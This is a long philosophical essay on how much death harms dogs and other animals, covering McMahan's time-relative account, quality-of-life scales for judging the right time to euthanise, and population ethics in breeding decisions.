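loss in death = good life lost × strength of connection

Here is how this works out for the dog at the vet's and a person of about forty, using invented figures. Each year of life is worth 10 units to both, and the strength of connection runs from 0 to 1.

| | Good life lost | Connection | Loss in death |
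|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 years × 10 = 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Person | 40 years × 10 = 400 | 0.9 | 360 |

The person loses nearly seven times as much as the dog without the discount, and twenty times as much with it. In *Sentient Nonpersons and the Disvalue of Death*, DeGrazia (2016) holds that death harms any sentient animal whose life is worth continuing. He doubts that theories of welfare alone can show that people ordinarily lose more than animals do, but thinks McMahan's account can. Giving the dog and the person the same 10 units a year may seem too generous to the dog, and McMahan thinks that animals' lives are usually less good than people's. Bradley, however, says he can't tell whether his own dog has a better life than he does.

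The connection would presumably be stronger to tomorrow than to the distant future. An average of 0.3 could come from 0.9 in the first year, followed by 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01. The total is still 18, but half of it comes from the first year. On this account, death is also worse for an adult dog than for a newborn puppy, even though the puppy loses more years. Dementia would reduce how much an old dog loses by dying.

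A loss of 18 is small compared with 360, but it can still be large compared with a person's reason for causing it. McMahan thinks that most farmed animals have some connection to their futures, pigs more than cows and cows more than chickens. He doubts that the extra pleasure people get from eating meat would usually outweigh what the animal loses. He thinks the pleasure the animal would get from eating over just the next month might be enough to outweigh the people's extra pleasure.

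### Trouble with discounting the future

Harman objects that the account would lead us to make bad decisions about sick animals. Tommy is a horse with an illness that will cause him no discomfort for five years, but will then cause months of agony and kill him. An operation now would cause two weeks of much milder suffering but give him fifteen more years of healthy life. We should surely operate. But if Tommy has almost no connection to the horse he will be in five years, he seems to have a strong interest in avoiding the operation and almost none in avoiding the agony.

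McMahan replies that an animal's future interests count as well as its present ones. Tommy will still be alive in five years whichever option we choose, and he will then have a very strong interest in not being in agony, so we should operate. This answers Harman's case as she describes it. But McMahan admits that cases are harder when one option is to let the animal die now, and he gives two examples.

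In Suffering Now, we can save an animal's life only by causing it a few days of moderate suffering. It will then have five neutral years followed by ten very happy ones. In Suffering Later, saving the animal will give it a few happy days and five neutral years, followed by weeks of intense suffering before it dies. Suppose that the first few days are worth 5 units, good or bad, that the later period is worth 100, and that the animal's connection to the later period is 0.01.

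| | First few days | Later period | Total without discount | Total with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering Now | −5 | +100 | +95 | −5 + 1 = −4 |
| Suffering Later | +5 | −100 | −95 | +5 − 1 = +4 |

With the discount, we should let the first animal die, even though it would have a long and happy life if saved, and save the second so that it can have a few pleasant days before its agony. McMahan finds the second result seriously counterintuitive.

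McMahan combines the account with the procreation asymmetry, the claim that there is a reason not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones. For an animal with no connection to its future, continuing to live is much like coming into existence, so its later suffering would count in full against saving it. McMahan extends this to animals that do have some connection. The proposal gives the right answer in Suffering Later. In Suffering Now, it makes saving an unconnected animal permissible but not required. However, dogs are presumably connected to their futures to some degree, and for connected animals the proposal may still imply that it is better to let them die in Suffering Now. McMahan concedes that this is implausible, though not highly so, but many owners who have nursed a young dog through an operation would find it highly implausible.

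Puppies raise a similar difficulty. Fuller discusses an infant whom a doctor can save, but who will then die at thirty. On McMahan's account, death at thirty is much worse than death in infancy, so it might seem kinder to let the infant die, which almost nobody believes. A vet who can give a newborn puppy four good years faces the same puzzle. McMahan replies that we can evaluate a death either by the individual's interests at the time or by its effect on the whole life, and that the second guides us here. Fuller objects that this describes our reactions without justifying them, though she thinks the account can survive the problem.

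McMahan's account still has defenders. *The Badness of Death* (2024) answers three of the counterexamples raised against it. Much of the newest work concerns abortion. Julian Kanu has proposed a rival "biological account", partly because McMahan's seems to imply that death wouldn't seriously harm a comatose infant. *Against the biological account of death* (2026) replies that McMahan's account fits some intuitions that Kanu's can't, and that our intuition about the comatose infant may be unreliable. The dog under anaesthetic doesn't raise the same problem, because it will still have its memories and attachments when it wakes.

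*Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* proposes that the harm of death is fundamentally the permanent end of processes such as circulation, respiration and metabolism, and that mental continuity only indicates how great the harm is. This would make it easy to say that death harms a dog. But trees respire and metabolise too, so a defender of the proposal needs to explain why felling an oak doesn't harm the oak.

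### What connects a dog to its future?

Nobody knows how to measure the dog's 0.3, and if the right figure were 0.6, the dog's loss would double to 36. Many philosophers have tied the figure, or something like it, to mental time travel, the ability to remember and anticipate particular events. The evidence that dogs can do this is disputed.

*Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* identifies a problem with cautiously assuming that animals are capable of mental time travel whenever we are unsure. Singer and Martha Nussbaum both recommend something like this. Nussbaum thinks that death is a harm when it interrupts projects that extend over time, and that mammals and birds have such projects but fish probably don't. But the more species we assume are capable of mental time travel, the more we should expect the ability to vary between them. The more it varies, the less sure we can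 be that a given animal's version supports long-term projects or connects the animal to its later self, which was the reason for caring about the ability.

The talk also argues that these theories exaggerate how much mental time travel contributes to human lives, and so set the standard for animals too high. This seems right about much of ordinary human life, where habit, skill, affection and knowing the people around us provide much of the connection from day to day. Dogs have all of these. A dog that greets the same person at the same door for ten years has a fairly stable point of view, even if it never imagines next week. But McMahan's account also counts intentions and desires about the distant future, and there is little sign that dogs have many of those.

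If connection to the future determined how much an individual matters, some people would matter more than others. Nulty (2026) accepts something close to this in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, and argues against the belief that all people have equal moral status because some have selves that extend much more robustly through time than others. McMahan's account doesn't imply this, because it is about how much an individual loses by dying. Two people can lose different amounts and still have an equal right not to be killed, and Regan would say the same about dogs.

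### What would have happened otherwise?

The deprivation account compares a death with what would have happened without it. This is simple enough for the dog at the vet's, which would have woken up and gone home, but less simple for farm animals. In *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, a summary of a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Solis asks us to imagine Annie, a cow who had a pleasant life on a humane farm until she was slaughtered this morning. To find out what Annie lost, we look for the possible world most like ours in which she didn't die this morning. She probably isn't living out her life in a sanctuary there, because few farmers can afford that and there are few sanctuaries. More likely, the machinery broke down and she will die a little later, or she escaped and is faring badly in the wild.

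If a cow's life is worth 10 units a year to her, and a breakdown would have delayed her slaughter by one day, she loses about 0.03 units by being killed on schedule. McMahan notes that beef cattle can live for thirty years or more but usually die at about three, so compared with a natural lifespan she loses about 270 units. Solis accepts that the smaller figure is nearer the truth on the ordinary deprivation account, which means that slaughter hardly harms her. This may help the case for humane farming, but Solis finds it hard to believe that slaughter matters so little, and suggests that we may need to revise the account.

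The smaller figure looks suspicious because Annie's prospects are poor mainly because of what the farmers intend. If they would kill her tomorrow anyway, killing her today counts as nearly harmless, and they could use the same excuse every day. A farmer deciding whether to send her to slaughter can instead compare slaughter with keeping her, and on that comparison slaughter means she loses the whole life she could have had. This is probably the better comparison for judging what the farmer does, but it doesn't settle how bad death was for Annie if nobody was ever going to keep her.

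Story avoids the comparison. Cattle form attachments that can last for years, prefer to graze and groom with particular companions, and are distressed when separated from them. Story argues that these relationships are valuable to cattle for their own sake, much as friendships are to us, and that losing something of that kind is generally bad for an individual, even if it would have been destroyed anyway. If someone smashes a vase you treasure, that is bad for you even if someone else would have smashed it an hour later. So Annie's death was bad for her in one way, even if she would otherwise have died the next day.

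Story acknowledges that the argument won't persuade people who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. The argument also implies that animals lose less by dying if they have never had the chance to form bonds. Many dairy cows are separated from their calves within hours of birth and moved repeatedly between groups, and Story notes that this is not good news for them.

Story writes only about cattle but thinks the argument extends to many other animals, and dogs are an obvious candidate. If it applies to dogs, putting an old dog to sleep is bad for the dog in one respect, because it ends the dog's relationship with the people it loves. Story doubts that a loss like this can be neatly weighed against the pain the dog avoids. But the relationship will end whether the dog dies today or in three months, so an owner choosing between the two can probably set that loss aside and consider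 what those three months would be like for the dog.

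## Can we tell whether a dog's life is worth living to it?

Even if we could detect that an old dog wanted to go on living, its owner still wouldn't know whether its remaining months were worth having. An animal can want to go on when its life is bad, or not want to when its life is good.

Arthur Schopenhauer described the will to live as a blind drive that keeps us striving without ever fully satisfying us. *Lives not worth living?*, an online forum post, draws on this idea to suggest, very tentatively, that people overrate their own lives when they judge them as a whole. Many people would reject that claim about themselves, but it is easier to accept that a dog could keep trying to survive even if its life were bad. A miserable dog chained in a cold yard still drinks because it is thirsty and would dodge a car because it is afraid.

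The opposite case is a dog two days after a major operation. It may refuse food, ignore its owner and hardly lift its head. If it has any attitude to staying alive, it isn't an eager one, yet it may have five happy years ahead.

### Where is zero?

Yeates defines the neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad for the one living it, by comparing life with having no experiences at all, as under a general anaesthetic. An afternoon is above the neutral point if it is better for the dog than being unconscious all afternoon.

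Choice tests rank an animal's options but can't place this zero. Suppose we could put numbers on how good an hour in each of three places feels to two dogs:

| | Concrete run | Garden | Sofa with owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented dog | +1 | +4 | +9 |
| Miserable dog | −9 | −6 | −1 |

A dog that enjoys every place it goes and a dog that suffers in all of them could both prefer the sofa to the garden and the garden to the run. If the gaps between the options were also the same, both dogs might push equally hard on a weighted door to get from the run to the garden, so their choices wouldn't show which one was suffering. Trying to get out of a place doesn't show that a dog is suffering there either, because it may be leaving a pleasant kitchen for a better time in the garden. To find the point where an experience is neither good nor bad, the dog would have to compare its options with unconsciousness,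 which it can't sample.

To say that a dog's good days outweigh its bad ones, we need a scale of welfare with a zero and comparable distances on either side of it. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also gives the size of the gaps, and a ratio scale, such as weight, adds a true zero. In *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare* (2022), the philosopher Heather Browning argues that different uses need different scales, and that we have good enough reason to represent animals' feelings on all three.

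Some researchers doubt that pain and pleasure are comparable. The *Frequently asked questions* of Welfare Footprint, a project that estimates how long animals spend in each, rejects the assumption that the two sit on one simple scale. If that is right, "neutral" could mean feeling neither, or feeling both in amounts that somehow balance.

Even if feelings have the right structure, nobody can observe a dog's feelings directly to check a measure of them, whereas we can check a thermometer by heating water and seeing whether the reading rises. *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (Browning 2023) proposes a four-step method based on robustness, roughly the idea that we can trust a result more when different measures agree on it. If an arthritic dog on a painkiller walks further, sleeps longer and lets people touch its hips, less pain explains all three better than coincidence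 does. This is good evidence that the dog feels better than it did, though it could still feel worse than neutral.

Dawkins (2023) would avoid the difficulty by defining welfare as health and having what one wants, without assuming consciousness. This definition works well for comparing two kennels but is less useful for a dog with incurable cancer that still wants to eat, because it doesn't specify how ill the dog must be before eating is no longer worth it.

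### A life worth living as a standard

The Farm Animal Welfare Council's report, FAWC (2009), proposed that every farm animal should have a life worth living from its own point of view, and that a growing number should have "a good life". *A life worth living?* (2010), a review by the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare (UFAW), says that for a life to be worth living, the animal's good experiences must outweigh the bad over its lifetime, and any suffering must be necessary, proportionate and minimal. An animal whose life does not meet these conditions "would be literally better off dead", and its keeper should quickly improve its life or kill it humanely.

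Yeates points out that the two requirements are separate. Whether pain was necessary matters for judging how people treated the animal, but an animal can suffer unnecessary pain and still have a life well worth living. A bull that spent years of pleasure in a field before a cruel death in a ring might still have had a life worth living to it. Yeates also splits FAWC's "life not worth living" into a life worth avoiding, in which the bad outweighs the good, and a "life worth nothing", in which they balance exactly.

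The animal welfare scientist David Mellor helped turn these categories into a scale with two levels above a neutral point and two below. But Mellor and Green (2011), in *Extending ideas about animal welfare assessment to include 'quality of life'*, call it "problematical" to apply the categories to a whole life, and are more confident in careful assessments over short periods. Mellor (2016), in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, considers the scale more useful for motivating people than for writing regulations.

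Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, doubts that anyone can work out how far a cow's friendships make up for chronic lameness, and fears that talk of balancing good against bad will excuse harms that people could remedy. Webster also objects that people, not the animal, make the judgement. A farmer may think a lame cow's life has worth as long as she gives milk, and the owner of an infirm old dog may prolong its life because it still gives and receives love. These are real dangers, but a judgement that people make can still be about the animal and can be right or wrong, as when a parent decides that a baby is in pain.

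In HuffPost's *Is "A Life Worth Living" a "Good Life?"*, the ethologist Marc Bekoff objects that the phrase "a life worth living" "cheapens the lives" of animals by setting a low bar that lets people go on using them. Bekoff expects that farmed animals wouldn't choose to live the same life again. Imagining that choice is a vivid way to think about the neutral point, though no animal could be given it. The "life worth living" standard also leaves out how long a life lasts. FAWC's *Education communication and knowledge application in relation to farm animal welfare* acknowledges that its definition puts no explicit moral value on extending an animal's life, and that people disagree about whether it should.

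Others think a life needs meaning, not only pleasant feelings, to be worth living. William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, wrote that without God our lives would be no different in kind from a dog's. Hauskeller, in *Living like a Dog*, replies that a happy life always has meaning for the one who lives it. A dog wastes nothing by living like a dog, though we may think a person who did so would be wasting their abilities.

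### Testing a dog's mood

People in low spirits tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. Judgement-bias tests look for the same tendency in animals. Mike Mendl and colleagues (2010), in *Dogs showing separation-related behaviour exhibit a 'pessimistic' cognitive bias*, tested 24 dogs at two British rehoming centres. They first left each dog alone for a few minutes and scored behaviour such as barking and scratching at the door. The dogs then learned that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another was empty, so they ran quickly to the first and more slowly to the second. Finally, the researchers put the bowl at points in between. To allow for some dogs being faster than others, they adjusted the times:

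score = 100 × (time to the ambiguous bowl − time to the food bowl) ÷ (time to the empty bowl − time to the food bowl)

If a dog takes two seconds to reach the food bowl and six to reach the empty one, taking three seconds to reach an ambiguous bowl scores 25 and taking five scores 75. A higher score suggests the dog expects less. Dogs that had been more upset at being left alone tended to score higher, even though they were not alone during the test, so their distress may have been part of a lasting low mood and not just a reaction to being left alone.

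Later studies give this reading mixed support. Karagiannis, Burman and Mills (2015) found that dogs with separation problems became less "pessimistic" during treatment with the antidepressant fluoxetine and a training plan. Vieira de Castro and colleagues (2020) tested 92 pet dogs and found more pessimism among those from training schools that relied on punishment. But Müller and colleagues (2012) found that a brief absence of the owner made no difference, and Burman and colleagues (2011) found that dogs ran more slowly to one of the ambiguous bowls after a food hunt meant to cheer them up, perhaps because they were disappointed that it had ended. Lagisz and colleagues (2020) pooled 71 studies of 22 species and found that animals in better conditions were more optimistic, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. A difference that small is useful for comparing groups,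 but an owner can't learn much from it about one dog.

Hamlaoui, Keeling and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating attentional scope as a novel indicator of emotional state in animals*, tested whether dogs in a good mood notice the whole of a picture before its details, as people tend to. They trained laboratory beagles to choose between large shapes made up of small ones, then tried to put them in different moods. Ten of the 21 dogs completed the study. After being given a treat toy, which should have put them in a good mood, the dogs attended more to the small shapes, the reverse of the prediction. When the researchers used play and petting instead, they found no significant differences. Dogs may differ from people here, or the treatments may not have produced the intended moods. The dogs' heart rhythms did suggest a good mood in the food experiment, but heart rhythm is also an indirect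 measure of mood and needs checking.

All these tests compare a dog with other dogs, or with itself on another day. A dog that scores as gloomy could still have a life well worth living, and a dog that scores as cheerful in a bad kennel might only be less miserable than the dogs around it.

### Asking the owner

Vets more often use questionnaires. In 2015, Belshaw and colleagues reviewed about fifty quality-of-life tools for dogs and found published evidence of reliability and validity for only a minority. One way to test validity is to check whether dogs known to differ in health get different scores. Yazbek and Fantoni's 2005 scale has twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 3, and dogs with cancer pain scored lower on it than healthy dogs.

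A stronger test is to change the dog's condition. In 2008, Dorothy Brown and colleagues gave 70 dogs with arthritis either the painkiller carprofen or a placebo, without telling the owners which. Owners of the dogs on carprofen reported more improvement on the Canine Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about pain and how much it interferes with activities such as walking and climbing stairs.

The placebo group matters because hope affects what owners see. Conzemius and Evans (2012) studied lame dogs that were all receiving a placebo, and used a plate in the floor to measure how much weight each leg bore. Many owners and vets reported improvement when the plate recorded none. An owner who has just paid for treatment may therefore be a poor judge of whether it worked.

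People can also be too pessimistic about life with an illness or disability. *Predicting quality of life outcomes as a guide for decision making* describes the "disability paradox": people who are ill or disabled typically report being happier than healthy people expect they would be in their place. Owners considering amputation for a dog with bone cancer may make the same mistake. When Dickerson and colleagues (2015) surveyed the owners of 64 dogs that had lost a leg, 78% said that their dog had adapted better than they expected. Owners who had agreed to the operation had a reason to judge it favourably, but a three-legged dog's ability to run about is easy to see.

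### A score for the dying dog

The best-known tool for the end of a dog's life is a scale that the American veterinary oncologist Alice Villalobos published in 2004. The owner gives the dog from 0 to 10 on seven items, with 10 the best:

| Item | What the owner considers |
|---|---|
| Hurt | Whether medicine controls the pain, and whether the dog can breathe properly |
| Hunger | Whether it eats enough, with hand-feeding or a feeding tube if necessary |
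| Hydration | Whether it drinks enough or needs fluids under the skin |
| Hygiene | Whether people can keep it clean, especially after it soils itself, and free of sores |
| Happiness | Whether it shows interest in its family and toys, or seems anxious, lonely or bored |
| Mobility | Whether it can get up and walk, alone or with a harness or cart |
| More good days than bad | Whether bad days, with vomiting or seizures for example, have begun to outnumber good ones |

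A total above 35 means that continuing care is acceptable. Villalobos chose this cut-off, which is half the maximum of 70, from clinical experience, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to the neutral point. The total can also be misleading. A dog in uncontrolled agony would score 0 for hurt, but with 6 in every other category it would total 36 and pass. Villalobos puts pain control and breathing first, so she would hardly accept that result, and an owner shouldn't either.

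The items also measure different things. Pain and happiness are parts of how the dog feels. Dehydration may make it feel ill, but a dog on fluids can be comfortable. Hygiene depends largely on the family's time and strength. The scale is most useful as a list of problems to fix, and repeating it every few days can reveal a gradual decline that someone constantly with the dog might miss.

### The right time to die

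Michael Cholbi offers a more exact standard in *The Euthanasia of Companion Animals* (2017). He applies a version of the deprivation account and concludes that the right time for euthanasia is when further life would neither benefit nor harm the dog. At that point the dog has had its "optimum life span".

Cholbi's example is Ridge, a twelve-year-old dog with cancer. The wording needs some care, which we can see by giving Ridge's next six months invented welfare scores:

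| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in that month | +6 | +4 | +1 | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| Total so far | 6 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If Ridge would otherwise die of his cancer after six months, the good and bad months cancel out, so dying today would be neither a benefit nor a harm. But he would lose three good months, so the best time for him to die is the end of the third month, when the total is highest. We should therefore compare dying today with dying on the best later date, not with a natural death, and this seems to be what Cholbi means by an optimum.

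The owner also has to look past the next few days, as with the dog that has just had a major operation. For Ridge, only the months ahead matter. If he had spent his first ten years in misery, the bad in his life as a whole might always outweigh the good, but that would be no reason to put him to sleep during a good spring.

Cholbi counts pleasure and pain towards a dog's welfare, but also whether it can do what dogs typically do, such as play with others, and what suits its particular personality. He therefore leaves the decision to the owner, or guardian, as he prefers to say, who knows the animal best. He borrows the philosopher Tony Milligan's example of two dogs with the same illness and pain, one of which suffered years of cruelty before its rescue. Letting that dog be in pain again would be crueller. The guardian isn't guessing what the dog would choose, as a relative might for a patient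 in a coma, because the dog was never able to make such a choice.

Surprisingly, the view implies that euthanasia is never optional. Before the right time it wrongs the animal, and from then on the guardian has a duty to do it. This seems too strict, because nobody can identify the exact day, and small errors near the peak hardly matter. In the table, Ridge loses one unit out of eleven by dying a month early or a month late. Cholbi accepts that guardians who act conscientiously and come close need not be blamed. Ridge loses far more if the guardian waits until the fifth or sixth month, so owners of dogs with steadily worsening diseases have some reason to err on the early side.

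### "But he's still eating"

The most common objection to setting a date for euthanasia is that a dog that still eats still wants to live. If a dog's appetite did show that it wanted to stay alive, putting it to sleep would override that wish.

Appetite is a desire for food, and it can rise or fall without any change in the dog's attitude to life. Steroids, which vets often give to dogs with cancer, can make them ravenous. So can capromorelin, which American regulators approved in 2016 to stimulate appetite in dogs. Genes matter too. Eleanor Raffan and colleagues (2016) found that about a quarter of the Labradors they studied carried a gene variant linked to greater interest in food. A Labrador may clear its bowl on its last morning because of its genes, so it would be odd to conclude that it wants to live more than a fussy whippet does.

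A dog that enjoys its dinner has one good thing in its day, which we should weigh against its pain. Losing interest in food is a more serious sign because it often means nausea or pain, but the cause can also be a rotten tooth, which a vet can remove.

Greeting is better evidence that a dog can still enjoy something, because few drugs or diseases would make a dog get up to meet one particular person. But it is evidence only about that minute. Excitement can mask pain, and a dog that wags its tail at the door may lie panting for the rest of the evening. An owner who is out all day also misses much of what happens before the greeting.

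Withdrawal can have a medical cause, though people often take it as a sign that a dog has decided it is time to die. Benjamin Hart argued in 1988 that sick animals' sleepiness, poor appetite and lack of interest evolved to help them fight infection. A dog that hides under the stairs may have a fever or a sore back, or it may be going deaf and no longer hear people come in. Some of these problems can be treated. If the dog is still withdrawn after treatment, it has probably lost most of what made its days good, which is a reason to consider euthanasia whether or not the dog has decided anything.

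### How owners decide

Most pet dogs die because someone decided to end their lives. Pegram and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 29,865 British dogs that had died and found that vets had put about 89% of them to sleep. Broom, in *Quality of life means welfare*, would use the word "euthanasia" only for killings that benefit the animal itself, so some of these deaths wouldn't count.

Mark Oyama and colleagues (2008), in *Perceptions and priorities of owners of dogs with heart disease*, asked 201 owners whether they would give up some of their dog's remaining time to make the rest better. Of those who answered, 86% would, and about half of these would give up as much as six months. Health economists use trades like this to measure how much an illness lowers people's quality of life. Someone who would swap twelve breathless months for six comfortable ones values a breathless month at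 half a comfortable one.

An owner can make this trade and still believe that the breathless months would be worth living, because half is more than nothing. Being willing to make it is therefore a good reason to choose a treatment that makes the dog comfortable but shortens its life. But to justify putting the dog to sleep, the owner has to believe that the months left would be worse for the dog than no experience at all.

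Owners' own interests also affect the decision. Cholbi thinks that people can act too soon because of money or too late because of attachment, although he allows them to consider the cost of treatment. Well-meaning people who agree about the facts can still reach radically different conclusions, which *Quality of life* attributes to the subjective step in every judgement about an animal's feelings. Deciding early which losses would matter most to a particular dog, and then keeping a diary of its good and bad days, doesn't remove this subjectivity, but it makes it harder for an owner to change the standard each week.

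### Drugs that lengthen dogs' lives

Researchers are also trying to postpone the decision, and they already know that diet can lengthen dogs' lives. Kealy and colleagues (2002) followed 48 Labradors in pairs, feeding one dog in each pair 25% less than the other throughout its life. The dogs fed less stayed leaner, developed chronic disease later, and had a median lifespan of 13.0 years, compared with 11.2 for the others.

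The American company Loyal is developing drugs for the same purpose. In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that LOY-001, an injection for large dogs, had a reasonable expectation of being effective, and in February 2025 it did the same for LOY-002, a daily pill for dogs aged ten or over. Conditional approval, which lets a company sell a drug while it gathers full evidence that it works, requires this step, and the company must also satisfy the agency on safety and manufacturing. Loyal's main trial of LOY-002 has enrolled about 1,300 dogs and compares the pill with a placebo. The Dog Aging Project, run by American universities, is testing rapamycin, a drug that lengthens the lives of mice and is used in people to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. Its trial, TRIAD, gives large middle-aged dogs rapamycin or a placebo for a year and then follows them to see how long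 they live.

These trials measure how long dogs live, but whether extra time is good for a dog depends on when in its life it comes. In Ridge's table, a drug that added two months like the first before his decline would add 12 units. One that prolonged the decline by two months like the fifth would subtract 8, unless his owner put him to sleep sooner. Most pet dogs die by euthanasia, so a lifespan trial also partly measures when owners choose it. If a drug makes old dogs livelier, their owners will probably wait longer, which may be a sign that the extra months are good. But a drug that only kept up a dog's appetite could also delay euthanasia if the owner was waiting for the dog to stop eating.

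## Is it good to bring another animal into existence?

An owner deciding when an old dog should die is thinking about an animal that already has pains, pleasures and favourite people, whereas someone deciding whether to breed a litter is thinking about puppies that will exist only if they are bred. If those puppies would grow up wanting to go on living, which is uncertain given the doubts about dogs' idea of the future, would that show that it was good to create them?

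A dog's wish to live wouldn't be a reason to breed the dog, and two comparisons in Frick's (2014) *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* help to explain why. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a good reason not to climb Everest, but owning one is no reason to climb it. Similarly, if you can't walk your neighbour's dog tomorrow, you shouldn't promise to, but being free tomorrow doesn't give you a reason to make the promise. In the same way, a dog's wish to live would give people a reason not to kill that dog, but if nobody breeds the dog, no wish goes unmet.

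Peter Singer once considered treating preferences as debts, an idea discussed in *Animal Population Ethics* (Dawson-Baglien, 2022). On this view, creating a dog with wants creates debts, and satisfying those wants cancels the debts. But then even the happiest dog adds no value overall, and it would have been better not to create a dog that had a wonderful life but missed one walk. Dawson-Baglien prefers to think of a new life as an investment, which can return more than was put in. This is more believable, but it assumes that a good life adds value to the world, which many philosophers deny.

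### One dog and five puppies

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals exist. Its main theories disagree even about very small cases. Suppose a dog called Bess has a lifetime welfare of 10, where 0 is the neutral point. Her owner could breed five puppies, each with a welfare of 2, without affecting Bess. In a second case, the puppies would inherit a painful disease and have a welfare of −2 each.

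| Theory | What counts | Five puppies at 2 | Five puppies at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of welfare | 10 → 20, a gain of 10 | 10 → 0, a loss of 10 |
| Average view | The sum divided by the number of dogs | 10 → 3.3, a loss of 6.7 | 10 → 0, a loss of 10 |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 3 | The sum of each dog's welfare minus 3 | 7 → 2, a loss of 5 | 7 → −18, a loss of 25 |
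| Prior-existence view | The welfare of dogs that exist whatever the owner does | No change | No change |

On the average view, the happy puppies count as a loss even though no dog is worse off. The view also implies, strangely, that creating a miserable dog can be an improvement. If the only dog in the world had a welfare of −10, adding a second at −8 would raise the average to −9.

On critical-level views, a life can be worth living and still not be good enough to improve the world. If the level is 3, creating five puppies with a welfare of 2 is a loss of 5, while creating one puppy at −1 is a loss of only 4. It would then be better to create one puppy whose life is worse than nothing than five whose lives are good. The average view ranks them the same way if the only animal already alive is at 10, since the average is then 4.5 with the one puppy and 3.3 with the five. The philosopher Gustaf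 Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion, and most people would take it as a strong objection to both views.

Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range, within which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. Dawson-Baglien points out that most animals' lives would probably fall within it, so a world full of happy simple animals would be no better than an empty one. Setting a lower level for simpler species avoids this, but then two lives that are equally good for the animals living them could count differently. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, reports Patrick Williamson's argument that critical-level views can't accommodate animals, whether or not the level is the same for every species.

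Dawson-Baglien also suggests changing the average view so that an animal with no lasting identity counts as, say, a tenth of an individual when we calculate the average. Taken literally, this can give the odd result that the average is higher than any animal's welfare. If Bess, at 10, counted as one and five mice at 2 counted as a tenth each, the average would be 20 ÷ 1.5, or about 13.3.

The prior-existence view counts the happy puppies as nothing, which is attractive because few people think that spaying a dog throws away something of moral value. But it also counts the sick puppies as nothing, and breeding five dogs that will suffer more than they enjoy seems plainly wrong. The procreation asymmetry fits both intuitions by counting the sick puppies as a loss of 10 and the happy ones as nothing.

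### Can the asymmetry be defended?

The asymmetry fits much of how people already think. Frick quotes the economist and philosopher John Broome, who points out that when a safer road saves a driver, the driver's future descendants will together enjoy far more welfare than the driver does, yet nobody counts them when deciding whether to improve the road. Similarly, vets and owners don't think that saving an unspayed bitch matters many times more than saving a spayed one, even if a good home is waiting for every puppy.

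Frick's defence begins with the claim that welfare matters only because the individuals who have it matter. Individuals matter because of their characteristics, and an individual who never exists has none. So if a happy person never comes to exist, there is nobody whose missing happiness should concern us. Frick writes about people, and thinks they matter partly because they can choose their own ends, which dogs perhaps can't. But the argument doesn't depend on this explanation, so anyone who thinks dogs matter for their own sake can apply it to dogs.

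Frick still has to explain why it is wrong to create the sick puppies, since they don't exist yet either. He argues that creating someone makes a moral standard apply, namely that this individual's life should be worth living. The sick puppies' lives would fail that standard, which is a reason not to breed them. The happy puppies' lives would meet it, but if nobody breeds them, the standard doesn't apply and nothing has gone wrong. The reasoning is the same as in the oxygen mask example, with a decent life in place of the mask.

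In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) reply to a later version of the argument. They find it more plausible than earlier defences, but conclude that it relies on a further asymmetry, which Frick doesn't explain and which in effect restates the first. This further asymmetry may enter when we compare a miserable puppy with a happy one. If a miserable puppy never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we should be glad either. If it does exist, its misery counts against having bred it, so why shouldn't a happy puppy's happiness count in favour? Frick answers that we can have a reason to avoid failing a standard without having a reason to create something that would meet it. That is convincing for promises, because keeping a promise leaves things about as good as if nobody had made it, but a puppy's pleasure in the sea seems to make things better than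 if the puppy had never existed.

*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when contrasting reasons that concern individuals with reasons that concern states of affairs. One can want a dog to be happy for the dog's sake, rather than to increase the amount of happiness in the world, without thinking that this reason applies only if the dog exists anyway.

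### Do a dog's pleasures make up for its pains?

Even a very happy dog will have ear infections, nights alone and probably a bad last week of life. If creating suffering is always bad and creating happiness is never good, then it seems nobody should ever breed a dog.

Christopher Belshaw accepts something close to this. On his account, suffering counts against a life whether or not the individual wanted to avoid it, but pleasures count in its favour only if the individual desired them in the right way. Animals and babies can't desire pleasures in that way, so their pleasures, however great, can't make up for their pains. He concludes that we shouldn't start such lives, and that if we think only of the animal or the baby, we should end them. He adds that people's own wishes, such as the wish to keep a pet, can outweigh these reasons.

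In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (*Journal of Controversial Ideas*, 2024), McMahan replies that Belshaw never explains how a person's own wishes could justify inflicting repeated suffering that nothing makes up for. He adds that Belshaw gives no argument for treating pleasure and pain so differently. If a good has to be desired in advance to count, a dog that has never seen snow gets nothing that counts from its first hour of rolling in it. But we could help the dog by arranging that hour, even though it can't want something it has never experienced. Similarly, if a dog's life can be good for it without a wish to live, the lack of that wish is no reason not to create the dog.

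McMahan proposes a weaker asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create happy lives but a less pressing one. It rests on the difference between good and better. Being created can be good for a puppy, but it can't be better for it than never existing, because then never existing would have been worse for it, and there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. In McMahan's view this weakens the reason to create happiness much more than the reason to avoid creating suffering. For equal amounts of happiness and suffering, he ranks the reasons like this, from strongest to weakest:

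1. not to make an existing individual suffer
2. not to create an individual who will suffer
3. to make an existing individual happier
4. to create an individual who will be happy

This ranking has two implications that seem right. An owner with a free afternoon has more reason to spend it with Bess than to arrange an equal amount of happiness for a dog that doesn't exist yet, and a breeder has strong reason to screen for disease.

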